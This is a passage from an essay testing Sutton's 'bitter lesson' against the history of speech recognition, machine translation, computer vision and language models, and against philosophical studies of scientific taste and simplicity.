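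The winning systems also kept a good deal of phonetics. Their dictionaries broke pronunciations into about 50 basic sounds, each modelled in the context of its neighbours, and many systems used acoustic measurements based on human hearing. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a National Academies chapter from the 1990s, reports that error rates had fallen more than fivefold in a decade.

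Speech recognition adopted neural networks gradually. Around 2010 they replaced the component that matched sounds to states within the hidden Markov model. Researchers then went back to rawer acoustic input and let the networks learn their own features. According to the blogger Nottingham, wav2vec 2.0 (2020) went further by learning its own units of speech from raw audio, and these units correspond to human phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. If so, the phoneme was a good description of speech all along, even though engineers no longer needed to supply it. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) converts audio to text without a pronunciation dictionary, but its input still uses a frequency scale based on how people hear pitch.

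### Machine translation

Early translation programs relied on bilingual dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. The commercial ones grew much as Go programs did, by accumulating entries and exceptions. But the field also had an elegant theory in the interlingua, a language-neutral notation for meaning. A program would translate each sentence into the notation, then from the notation into any other language. Nine languages need 72 translators if each pair has one for each direction, but only 18 converters if all of them go through an interlingua. Researchers built interlingua systems for narrow subjects, but nobody managed to write a notation that covered what people say in general.

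Logic had a similar appeal throughout computational linguistics. Eugene Charniak, who received the field's lifetime award in 2011, said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that the underlying mathematics was logical and symbolic (Brown University, *Charniak gets lifetime award*, 2011). This supports the argument against taste much better than anything from chess does, because logic is compact, general and beautiful, and able researchers spent years on it before giving it up.

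The statistical approach was also old. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, trace it to a proposal that Warren Weaver made in 1949 and that researchers soon abandoned. IBM's speech group revived it in 1987, using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The formula was the one for speech with the letters changed:

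Ê = arg max P(F|E) P(E)

The program treats a French sentence as an English sentence that has passed through a noisy channel, and looks for the most likely original. Jelinek describes this as pretending that the speaker thinks in English, and nobody took the model for a theory of French.

The program learned P(F|E) by matching words across sentence pairs. Suppose the training data pairs "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first, any French word in a pair might go with any English word. But "la" and "the" occur together in both pairs, so training raises the probability of that match, which leaves "maison" for "house" and "fleur" for "flower". With millions of sentence pairs, the same process produces a rough dictionary without anyone writing the entries by hand.

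When the IBM group submitted its first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected them, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". As a judgement about which method would translate better, the remark was badly wrong. But the method took a long time to succeed. Berger (1994), describing IBM's system in its fifth year, concedes that fully automatic high-quality translation was still far off.

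Statistical systems took over in the 2000s, and neural networks later replaced them. When Google switched to neural translation in 2016, its human evaluators found about 60% fewer errors than with the statistical system. A neural translator estimates the probability of each English word directly from the French sentence and the English words so far. It doesn't use IBM's division into two probabilities, so this time an elegant formula was among the methods replaced. General-purpose language models can now translate too, but they still learn from text that people wrote, including many human translations.

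### Computer vision

Sutton's list of discarded ideas in vision consists of edges, generalized cylinders and SIFT features. They had little in common as theories.

In 1971 Thomas Binford proposed the generalized cylinder, the solid that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along a line, possibly changing size. A circle that widens and narrows as it rises makes a vase, and a dozen linked cylinders make a passable human figure. If vision worked by recovering such parts, a small set of shapes could describe a huge range of objects, seen from any angle. This is the most elegant of the discarded ideas in Sutton's essay. In real photographs, though, shadows, texture and clutter make the outlines of the parts very hard to find, and a bush or a crumpled shirt has no short description in cylinders. By the 1990s, long before deep learning became dominant, researchers had largely moved on to comparing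 images more directly.

SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, was one of the more successful replacements. It finds distinctive points in an image, works out the scale and orientation of each, and records the brightness changes around it as a list of 128 numbers. Cancelling out scale and rotation is a principled idea, but Lowe chose details such as the length of the list by experiment. A person designed the features, which were neither a theory of objects nor a set of expert rules, and a learning algorithm then used them to classify images.

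The decisive comparison came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could guess five categories for each photograph, and an error was counted only if all five were wrong. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined SIFT with other hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. The 2015 winner, also a neural network, had an error rate below 4%, and the organisers ended the contest after 2017.

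The 2012 network still relied on human ideas. Its main operation, convolution, applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the image. This assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Krizhevsky and colleagues also added shifted and mirrored copies of the training photographs, because they knew that these changes don't alter what a photograph shows. Training produced detectors for edges at various angles in the network's first layer, and edges were among the ideas Sutton listed as discarded.

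Sutton acknowledged that modern networks had convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" built in. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed most of these assumptions too. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the start, however far apart they are. Nottingham recounts that it outperformed convolutional networks once it had trained on about 300 million images. With only ImageNet's 1.2 million, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, so the built-in assumptions helped when data were scarce. The transformer also learned which patches were neighbours, although it was given no information about their arrangement.

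Later evidence complicates this apparent repeat of the bitter lesson. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks at a similar scale and found that they roughly matched vision transformers. With enough data and computation, convolution was unnecessary but not harmful. The same was true of the symmetry that AlphaZero did without. In vision, then, one elegant theory, generalized cylinders, clearly lost, while one elegant assumption, convolution, remains competitive. Judging how typical either case is of the field requires a broader measure than famous contests, such as a survey of computer vision abstracts.

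### Whether predicting language explains it

Wilks (1993), who sided with the symbolic school of machine translation, called the published quarrel between rationalists and empiricists in his field "silly", because everyone who works on translation has to care about success. The quarrel is harder to dismiss in linguistics, because a linguist who wants to know how people produce and understand sentences can reasonably ask whether a program that predicts text explains anything.

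In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira contrast physics, where short formulas explain a great deal, with English, whose grammar fills over 1,700 pages even in an incomplete, informal version. They tell their colleagues to "stop acting as if our goal is to author extremely elegant theories" and to use data instead. In their experience, simple models with a lot of data always beat elaborate models with less. Translation systems of the time mostly looked up phrases in very large memorised tables, and used general rules only where they worked better than memorising, such as for dates and numbers.

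Part of the advice from Halevy and colleagues has aged badly. They recommended relying on the words that people already have. They warned against learned abstract representations that match nothing in language, which they thought were hard to learn and lost information. Today's language models turn every word into such a representation, a learned list of numbers. Halevy and colleagues had given up on elegant theories but still trusted a human vocabulary, and systems that used more data and computation overtook those built on either.

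Chomsky gave the opposing view at MIT in 2011, when the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about statistical models. In Language Log's transcript, *Keynote Panel*, he complains of a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". He argues that a statistical analysis of extensive videotapes of swarming bees might predict the next swarm better than bee scientists could, but the scientists wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to make that kind of prediction. They do experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave an odour trail. Similarly, tapes of leaves blowing about outside a window would predict the view better than any physicist could, but would yield no physics. He returned to the subject the next year in an interview, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012).

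Chomsky said that statistics does work when researchers combine it with facts about the structure of language, and he used a mistake of his own as the example. In the 1950s he had assumed that listeners could find where words begin by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. A former student, Charles Yang, showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It finds words much better with the added constraint that each word has a single main stress.

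In his reply, also from 2011, Norvig accepts that engineering success is not the aim of science, but he counts it as evidence that a model has something right. He also argues that neat rules are often wrong. His example is the spelling rule "I before E except after C", which he checked against a trillion words of text. "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" makes the rule feel more complete but lowers its accuracy to 75%, because words like "science" and "ancient" outnumber words like "receive".

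Norvig makes a similar complaint about Chomsky's well-known proposal that a single yes-or-no setting in the mind determines whether a language lets speakers drop pronouns. Spanish speakers say "tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", and English speakers say "I'm hungry". But English speakers also drop pronouns in casual speech, so one setting is too simple to explain the facts. Norvig thinks Chomsky protects simple theories from such facts by ruling that what people actually say is not the subject matter of linguistics. He relates the disagreement to Leo Breiman's division of his fellow statisticians into those who assume a simple model of nature and those who use whatever predicts well.

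Norvig concedes more to Chomsky than he seems to notice. He says a bigger table of letter sequences could be ten times more accurate at spelling but would give no concise insight into how spelling works. That would require a model with sounds, syllables and the language each word came from. He also imagines the justices of the US Supreme Court each shaking hands with all the others. A table and the formula n(n − 1)/2 give the same number of handshakes for up to nine justices, so they are the same theory for those cases. Only the formula gives the answer if Congress adds a tenth justice, which is a practical reason to want a compact account, provided that the account is true.

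Chomsky's bees and Norvig's tenth justice both raise the question of what happens outside the data. Someone who has only watched swarms doesn't know what bees would do on an island. Chomsky is right that good prediction under familiar conditions doesn't settle that question, and Norvig is right that neatness doesn't either. Researchers can test either kind of account by changing the conditions, and they have begun to do so with language models.

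### Language models as tests of linguistic theory

In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that programs such as ChatGPT can learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, their success with English would reveal little about why human languages have the form they do.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024. One of them was Christopher Potts, the linguist who defended interpretability against the bitter lesson. They trained small language models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions had their words shuffled or partly reversed. In others, a marker that showed whether the subject was singular or plural came a fixed number of words after the verb. No known human language has a grammatical rule that works by counting words. The models learned ordinary English more readily than the impossible versions, and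 learned the marker most easily when it came right after the verb.

Later results are mixed. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to twelve languages and found that the models could mostly, but not perfectly, distinguish real languages from impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) found that in most of their comparisons a model learned the impossible version about as easily as the real one. Chomsky's claim that models learn both equally easily was too strong for English, but these networks' biases don't match people's closely enough to explain why languages are as they are. A theory of the limits on human grammar might still explain that, regardless of how well it has worked in engineering.

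The tree structures that linguists draw for sentences also remain useful as descriptions, although most modern translation systems have no hand-written grammar and don't construct trees. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning trained a probe on BERT, a language model from Google, and could recover much of each sentence's tree from the distances between its words in the network's internal activity. The linguists' description therefore fits that activity, even though BERT's builders never supplied it. As with AlphaZero, the probe does not prove that the network uses the trees.

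Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) used language models to explain how a rare English pattern can be learned, rather than only to predict it. English allows "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally can't go with a plural. They removed every example of the pattern from about 100 million words of training text and trained new models on the rest, an experiment nobody can run on children. The models still preferred the real pattern to scrambled versions of it, but they did worse when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days". A learner can therefore pick up much of the rare pattern from more common ones, with no rule devoted to it.

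## Measurements of the whole record and disputes over how to read it

Sutton chose chess, Go, speech and vision as his examples, and people arguing for a thesis tend to choose examples that fit it. Other researchers have measured the record more widely, scoring thousands of computer vision papers and estimating how much of the progress in language models came from computation.

### Twenty years of computer vision papers

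Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, took about 200 random papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a major computer vision conference. They gave each title and abstract to three language models, which scored it from 0 to 10 on each of five questions:

- Does the idea rely on learning from data rather than on engineered knowledge?
- Does it rely on search rather than rules of thumb?
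- Would it keep improving with more computation?
- Is it general rather than specific?
- Does it follow fundamental principles of computation and mathematics rather than imitate human thought?

The scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, fastest between 2015 and 2020. The scores for search did not rise, although search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. Papers with higher total scores tended to get more citations, but the link was usually weak. The total score explained 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) among the 2015 papers, about 13% in 2016 and 2017, and almost none in 2010, 2011 or 2021. Among the 2015 papers, a total score ten points higher, out of 50, was associated with roughly four times as many citations.

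These results are hard to interpret because the scoring instructions list deep learning as an example of a general method and hand-crafted features as an example of engineering. An abstract that mentions a neural network therefore scores well almost by definition, so the rising scores may mostly reflect vision researchers' switch to neural networks, which nobody disputes. Citations show what other researchers chose to follow, so a fashion would produce the same correlation as a real advantage. Yousefi and Collins also acknowledge that no human experts checked the scores.

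The study provides even less evidence about elegance. The instructions list Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as an example of a fundamental principle, so a paper built on a formal idea of simplicity would gain points for agreeing with the bitter lesson. Agreement between the three models' scores on this question was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 on the other four. The study supports the claim that vision researchers gave up hand-built features, but not that they gave up elegant ideas or that such ideas failed them.

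### How much of the progress came from computation

Progress is easier to measure in language models, because researchers can test old and new models on the same text. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training text (D):

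loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

They then multiplied each model's N and D by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date. If a 2020 model does better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the formula treats the 2020 model as a larger one trained on more text. The growth rate of those factors is the estimate of algorithmic progress.

By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. That implies a reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the computation developers used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling up models and data and 5–40% to algorithms. They also note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold, and that new algorithms and increases in computation tended to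 arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

These percentages don't divide progress the way Sutton does, so they support him less clearly than they appear to. "Algorithms" here covers everything except size that made models better, including cleaner data. Some of the biggest algorithmic advances were also more general methods. The transformer, for example, counts as an algorithm, although its inventors presented it as a simple design that removed components earlier models had relied on. The 5–40% is therefore not the share of progress owed to human knowledge of language, and the rest doesn't measure how often elegant ideas failed.

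### Turning an algorithm into computation

Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the amount of computation the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the new method needs. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4, so switching to the new method has the same effect as quadrupling the computation used with the old one.

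The gain can depend on the size of the budget. Take an invented case in which the old method's error is C^(−1/4) and the new method's is C^(−1/3):

| Error to reach | Computation, old method | Computation, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The new method always needs C^(3/4) compute to match the old method's result with C, so the gain is C ÷ C^(3/4) = C^(1/4). The idea is the same in every row, but someone who tried it on a small computer would have called it a minor improvement.

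Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a case of this. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating from their fitted curves, they estimated a 352-fold gain from an early transformer at the amounts of computation used in 2023. Most of the later refinements they tested each gave less than a twofold gain, which was about the same at every size.

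Their reconstruction accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the transformer and a corrected rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, both of which help more at larger budgets. At the smallest budgets, they estimate that all the known gains together come to under 100-fold.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each word. These models become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no improvement over time.

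I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 352.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the number rests on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the LSTM's curve would change it a lot. The claim that the gap grows with scale is better supported, because the gap had already widened within the tested range. In this case a good idea and a growing budget each increased the other's effect, so there is no fixed way to divide the credit between them.

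The trend itself could also change. Suppose the loss of a developer's new models began to fall several times faster than before. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computation, would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further cut in loss takes more computation than the last. Bigger budgets, better algorithms and better data could each speed up the fall, and a record of losses alone can't show which was responsible. If better methods were the main cause, forecasts based on computation alone would have missed the acceleration. Sutton's claim would still hold as long as the new methods were general.

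### Where the human ingenuity went

Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that people still contribute ingenuity, but now put it into the design of the network, the training procedure and the data. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without human ingenuity.

One of Brooks's examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. A network can't easily learn that from photographs, since the colour a camera records depends on much more than the object's colour. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for this, or they could collect and label enough photographs to teach the network to do it. Brooks thinks the labelling builds in knowledge just as much.

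Sutton could reply that it matters what researchers apply their ingenuity to. A list of chess features helps only with chess, while a better training method helps with many problems and may help more as budgets grow, as the transformer did. A commenter on Brooks's post suggests the sensible middle position of building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but adds that it is not at all obvious how to do this.

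Brooks also argued that the approach was becoming unaffordable, because chips were improving more slowly and using more power. He was wrong about this, at least for language models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models grew about fourfold a year. Nielsen had guessed better, expecting computing power per dollar to improve another million-fold over the following decades. He also thought that many organisations might eventually spend millions of dollars on training a network.

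Sutton has since moved closer to Brooks on data. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that large language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he says would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He also said, much as Brooks had about network design, that researchers deserve the credit when today's networks generalise well to new situations, because they keep trying designs until one works.

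*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, explains why chess was a misleading guide to language. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write the text a language model learns from. According to the post, scaling therefore made the field more dependent on human knowledge. It compares choosing training text to suit particular tests with the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand.

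Andrew Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that Sutton's alternative, learning everything from scratch, would take enormously more computation. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitating people and learning by reward complement each other. The leading systems still start from human text.

Many people cite language models as the lesson's greatest success because they run on computation. If experience-based systems replace them, Sutton will count that as a success too, because language models relied on human knowledge. If both count, nothing that happens to language models could count against the lesson, which makes it weaker evidence. Its defenders can avoid this problem by keeping to the original wording, which concerned researchers' own knowledge of a domain, not the knowledge in training data. Language models would then support the lesson,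 but their replacement would not be another instance of it.

### Hardware and the ideas that win

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Most of their components existed decades before the networks worked well, but the networks needed huge numbers of simple calculations done in parallel. Graphics chips, developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at this. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

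The transformer may have had this kind of luck. During training it can process all the words of a text at once, which suits modern chips, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations, not hours, so their estimates leave out this advantage. They also warn that researchers spent years working out how best to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. More work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the related possibility that developers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time.

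Sutton could accept nearly all of this. If computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that suits the available computation, for whatever reason, is a sensible choice. But the argument against taste then loses much of its support. An idea that lost because it ran badly on graphics chips may still have been good, and its defeat is weak evidence against the judgement of the people who liked it.

### What the lesson rules out

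Sutton claims that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Nielsen objects that this could mean in five years or in a hundred. Someone choosing a method for the next decade learns little from the claim, and whenever a hybrid of knowledge and computation is winning, a defender can say that general methods will eventually overtake it.

Nielsen also thinks Sutton's examples come from too narrow a range of problems. Operating systems and pocket calculators run on ordinary programs written by people. He says human understanding has improved the factoring of whole numbers far more than faster chips have. Nielsen suspects that excluding such problems from AI would define AI as whatever people have trouble programming by hand, which would make the lesson true almost by definition. Language models now write a great deal of software, which weakens the contrast with AI problems, though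 what they write is still ordinary code rather than a trained network doing the job of an operating system.

His most relevant examples come from physics. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some problems, such as simulating the forces inside atomic nuclei, are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become manageable once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, added protein folding as another example, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

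If Rezende is right, the lesson almost recommends elegance, because the knowledge worth building in would be the kind people can express in compact mathematics. But protein folding has since become a less convincing example. In 2024 the developers of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, reported that they had been able to remove the built-in treatment of rotations and shifts, which they did to simplify the design. The elegant assumption was true, but the program worked without it, just as AlphaZero worked without being given the symmetry of the Go board.

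### Which ideas people count

Backpropagation lets gradient descent work in a network of many layers. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the error to find, in a single pass, how much each weight contributed to that error. It is short and general, and mathematicians find it attractive. Convolution is also a compact idea, and so is attention, the operation that passes information between words in a transformer. Temporal-difference learning, for which Sutton is best known, is another. In it, a program corrects its forecast by comparing it with its own later forecast.

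All of these ideas succeeded, and they appear in histories of AI as general methods that exploit computation. Nobody counts them as victories for researchers' taste. Logic and generalized cylinders were also elegant, but they appear as defeats for human knowledge. A history that classifies successes and failures this way will always seem to show that taste misleads.

Failed attempts at brute force are also easy to forget. In the late 1950s, Richard Friedberg at IBM tried to get a computer to write small programs by making random changes and keeping those that seemed to help. The method was general, needed almost no human knowledge and used a lot of computer time, but it achieved next to nothing. Sutton's essay leaves out such cases because it compares the methods that eventually won with the ones they beat.

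Suppose researchers tried 100 designs built on human knowledge and 100 general ones, and ten of each succeeded. A historian who collected only the knowledge-based failures and the general successes would have 100 cases that all seemed to favor general designs, even though the two approaches had done equally well.

This doesn't refute Sutton, whose claim about which methods end up on top could be true even if most general methods fail. The argument against taste needs a comparison between the success rates of ideas that researchers found elegant and ideas that they didn't. Neither the CVPR study nor the estimates of algorithmic progress provide one. A proper test would have researchers rate new ideas for elegance before anyone knew how they would perform, then track the ideas long enough to see how they did at scale. Results at scale matter because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, some algorithms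 might do worse than their rivals in small experiments but better in large ones.

### Whether the lesson is exempt from itself

Nielsen praises the bitter lesson's "pleasing clarity" and admits that his own conclusion, which amounts to "well, it depends", is much less satisfying. The bitter lesson is itself a neat account, so anyone who uses it to discredit neat accounts has to explain why it is exempt.

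Sutton welcomed the lesson, though he says the losing researchers disliked it. This weakens one possible answer, that people are less likely to fool themselves into a conclusion they find unwelcome. Sutton told Patel that he had always been "hoping or rooting for the simple basic principles", and found it gratifying that they had won. He recalled that researchers in the early days of AI called search and learning "weak methods" because they did not use human knowledge. Sutton preferred them anyway for their simplicity, and in his view he was proved right, so in his own career a taste for simple ideas led to the winning methods.

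A better reason to take the bitter lesson seriously is that people can check it against the record, whether or not they find it satisfying. The results are mixed. The lesson fits the replacement of Stockfish's handwritten formula very well, but it fits the DARPA speech contest badly. Nielsen treats it as a heuristic to keep in mind, not an argument that applies everywhere.

Sutton has made modest claims for the bitter lesson. Patel asked him whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense again once AI systems do the research, since the supply of researchers would then grow as fast as the supply of computation. Sutton doubted it, but he called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. Someone who accepts the lesson on those terms is accepting a neat account because it has passed some tests, and so has no reason to reject a neat account of what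 a network computes before testing it too.

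## Studies of scientific taste and of the human preference for simple explanations

Nobody has kept a long record of AI researchers' taste and checked it against results. Philosophers and historians, mostly studying physics and astronomy, have asked how scientific taste forms and whether it leads scientists towards the truth. Psychologists have tested whether people favour simple explanations more than the evidence warrants.

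### How past success shapes taste

The philosopher James McAllister argues in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996) that scientists learn what to find beautiful from what has worked, a process he calls the aesthetic induction. A scientific community comes to like the properties that its successful theories shared, such as a kind of symmetry or being easy to picture. These preferences make up the community's aesthetic canon. Each property's weight in the canon rises and falls with the success that the community credits to all its theories with that property. Scientists mostly form these preferences without noticing.

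The weight scientists give a property depends on the whole record of theories that have it, so it changes slowly. As an invented example, suppose the weight is the average success score of those theories, and ten of them each score 0.9. An eleventh that scores only 0.2 lowers the weight to 0.84. After five such failures in a row it is still 0.67, so scientists would go on liking the property for some time after it had stopped working. A successful theory of an unfamiliar kind looks ugly at first, because its properties have had no time to gain weight.

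McAllister contrasts taste with empirical criteria, such as agreement with the data and freedom from contradiction, which hardly change over time. When the two conflict badly enough, the scientific community splits. Conservatives stay with familiar kinds of theory, while progressives follow the evidence and often say they don't care about beauty. For McAllister, a scientific revolution happens when a community gives up its aesthetic canon. A new canon then starts to form around the theories that won.

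Nineteenth-century physics went through most of this cycle. Mechanical explanations of heat and fluids had succeeded, and by 1884 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, judged whether he understood something in physics by whether he could build a mechanical model of it. Models of electromagnetism became increasingly intricate arrangements of wheels, weights and springs. Maxwell, who had devised one himself, eventually stopped looking for such models and kept only the equations.

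### Circles and ellipses

McAllister's main example from astronomy is the belief that planets move uniformly in circles, or in combinations of circles. Ptolemy's ancient system broke this rule with a device called the equant, which made a planet's motion uniform only as seen from a point away from the centre of its circle. Copernicus removed the equant in 1543. His theory was not clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's, but it better satisfied the old taste for uniform circular motion, and several leading astronomers admired it for that. Tycho Brahe thought the Earth did not move, yet in 1587 he called the equant far more absurd than a moving Earth. McAllister therefore denies that Copernicus started a revolution in astronomy.

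Johannes Kepler tried to fit a curve to Brahe's observations of Mars. A circle bulged too far outwards, by a little over half a per cent of the orbit's average radius, and an egg-shaped oval was too far inwards by about half as much. An ellipse between the two fitted. Before Kepler published this in 1609, the astronomer David Fabricius told him that it would be much better to keep the perfect circle and explain the difference with another small circle. Galileo knew Kepler's work but still left ellipses out of his 1632 book on the rival world systems.

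Opinion shifted after 1627, when Kepler published tables of planetary positions that astronomers could easily check. Peter Crüger, a professor in Danzig, had rejected Kepler's hypotheses in 1624. Five years later, after working with the tables, he wrote that he was "no longer repelled by the elliptical form" of the orbits.

The taste for circles held astronomers back, but an ellipse is also a tidy idea. Kepler replaced each planet's combination of circles with a single ellipse, and Newton later derived that curve from one law of gravity. An astronomer who wanted the most compact description, whatever shape it used, would have had good reason to welcome Kepler's theory.

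A liking for simplicity can also mislead. McAllister's earlier paper, *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (1989), notes that the chemist John Dalton expected elements to combine in the simplest proportions, and so gave water a formula that we would write as HO. The physicist Ernst Mach wanted science to assume as little as possible, and he was among the last notable physicists to doubt that atoms exist. Copernicus, Dalton and Mach each meant something different by simplicity, so a taste for it has no single track record by which to judge its reliability.

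### Whether beauty can still point to the truth

McAllister argues that if some property of theories does go with success, the aesthetic induction is at least as likely as any other method to find it. But he sees little evidence that scientists in any field have found one yet, because choosing theories for their beauty would then have succeeded more obviously. Paul Dirac, for example, found quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, too ugly to accept as close to the truth, even though its predictions for some quantities agreed with measurement to within a few parts per million.

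Scientists guided by taste have sometimes chosen the better theory. In the 1920s British physicists preferred Einstein's theory of gravity to that of their compatriot Alfred North Whitehead, although both fitted the observations of the time. Desmet explains their choice by the aesthetic induction. Later measurements counted against Whitehead's theory.

The philosopher Theo Kuipers, in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, offers a partial defence of taste. He thinks that the aesthetic induction combines two processes. One resembles the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after repeated exposure. Kuipers tested this informally at a talk by showing about 30 people the opening sequence of a television series. About 40% of those who had hardly ever watched the series found the sequence particularly beautiful, compared with 80% of those who had seen it several times, though people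 who liked it may also have watched more often. The other process is an expectation that the next successful theory will share a feature of past ones, and only this expectation gives anyone a reason to believe a theory.

Kuipers makes the argument precise by treating a theory as the set of possibilities it allows. A theory moves closer to the truth if it rules out more of the wrong possibilities without losing any of the right ones. If every real orbit is symmetrical about some axis, then adding that requirement to a theory of orbits rules out only lopsided ones, all of them wrong, and the theory improves. Requiring circles would rule out the real orbits as well. A beautiful feature is therefore a sign of truth only if the truth has that feature, and scientists usually have to judge this from the record of past theories. Kuipers considers that record weaker evidence than success in explaining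 an observed law. He also points out that the argument doesn't depend on beauty, since any feature with the same record would be equally good evidence. On his view, someone who trusts short accounts of neural networks needs a record of short accounts that proved faithful.

Maxwell (2004), in *Comprehensibility rather than Beauty*, argues that scientists have a better reason to prefer unified theories than the past success of such theories. He imagines one theory that agrees with Newton's law of gravity until midnight tonight and then switches to a different law, and another that makes an exception for pairs of thousand-ton gold spheres. Both fit every observation so far, and anyone could invent endlessly many more like them, but scientists never test them. In his view, scientists who ignore such theories already assume that nature is not patched together in this way. He wants them to state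 the assumption openly and to revise its more specific versions when research stalls.

Maxwell objects that the aesthetic induction is backward-looking, so it cannot help anyone find a revolutionary theory. He would replace beauty with comprehensibility, by which he mainly means unity, with the same laws holding for all phenomena. He argues that revolutions in physics, however strange they looked at the time, have all been steps towards unity. Newton, for example, brought falling bodies and planets under the same laws.

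Maxwell explains better than McAllister why nobody takes the midnight theory seriously. But Maxwell's argument is about the laws of nature, and a trained network obeys those laws whatever weights it learns. The network could still have learned one rule with a thousand exceptions, in which case the patched-up account would be the true one.

The philosopher David Davies has questioned which of McAllister's criteria are really aesthetic, whether it is rational to appeal to them, and whether scientific revolutions as McAllister describes them are rational. The first doubt matters most here, because McAllister counts agreement with a general picture of the world and resemblance to a familiar model as aesthetic properties. He conceded in 1989 that people had not generally classed these as aesthetic. With criteria this broad, the wish for a chess program that thinks like a person would also count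 as aesthetic. This makes McAllister's theory easy to apply to AI, but a failure of "taste" in his sense need not be a failure of elegance.

### Particle physics and what scientists believe

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in her book *Lost in Math* (2018) that a love of beautiful mathematics had led her field astray. One of her main examples is the mass of the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. In the standard theory, this mass is what remains after much larger contributions cancel. If the theory holds up to the energies at which quantum effects of gravity become important, these contributions have to cancel to more than 30 decimal places. Many physicists thought such a coincidence too ugly to be true. They preferred supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner and makes most of the cancellation automatic.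 Many expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partners. It found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found none of the partners.

The partners may exist but be too heavy for the collider to produce. Similar reasoning had worked in 1974, when Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used it to estimate the mass of the charm quark before experimenters found it. McAllister's theory would predict that such a success produces a taste that outlasts the evidence for it. Particle physicists also had to wait a long time to test their idea, because a new collider takes decades to plan and build. Researchers studying a neural network can often test an attractive idea the same day by altering the network, so a misleading taste should do less damage there if they run the test.

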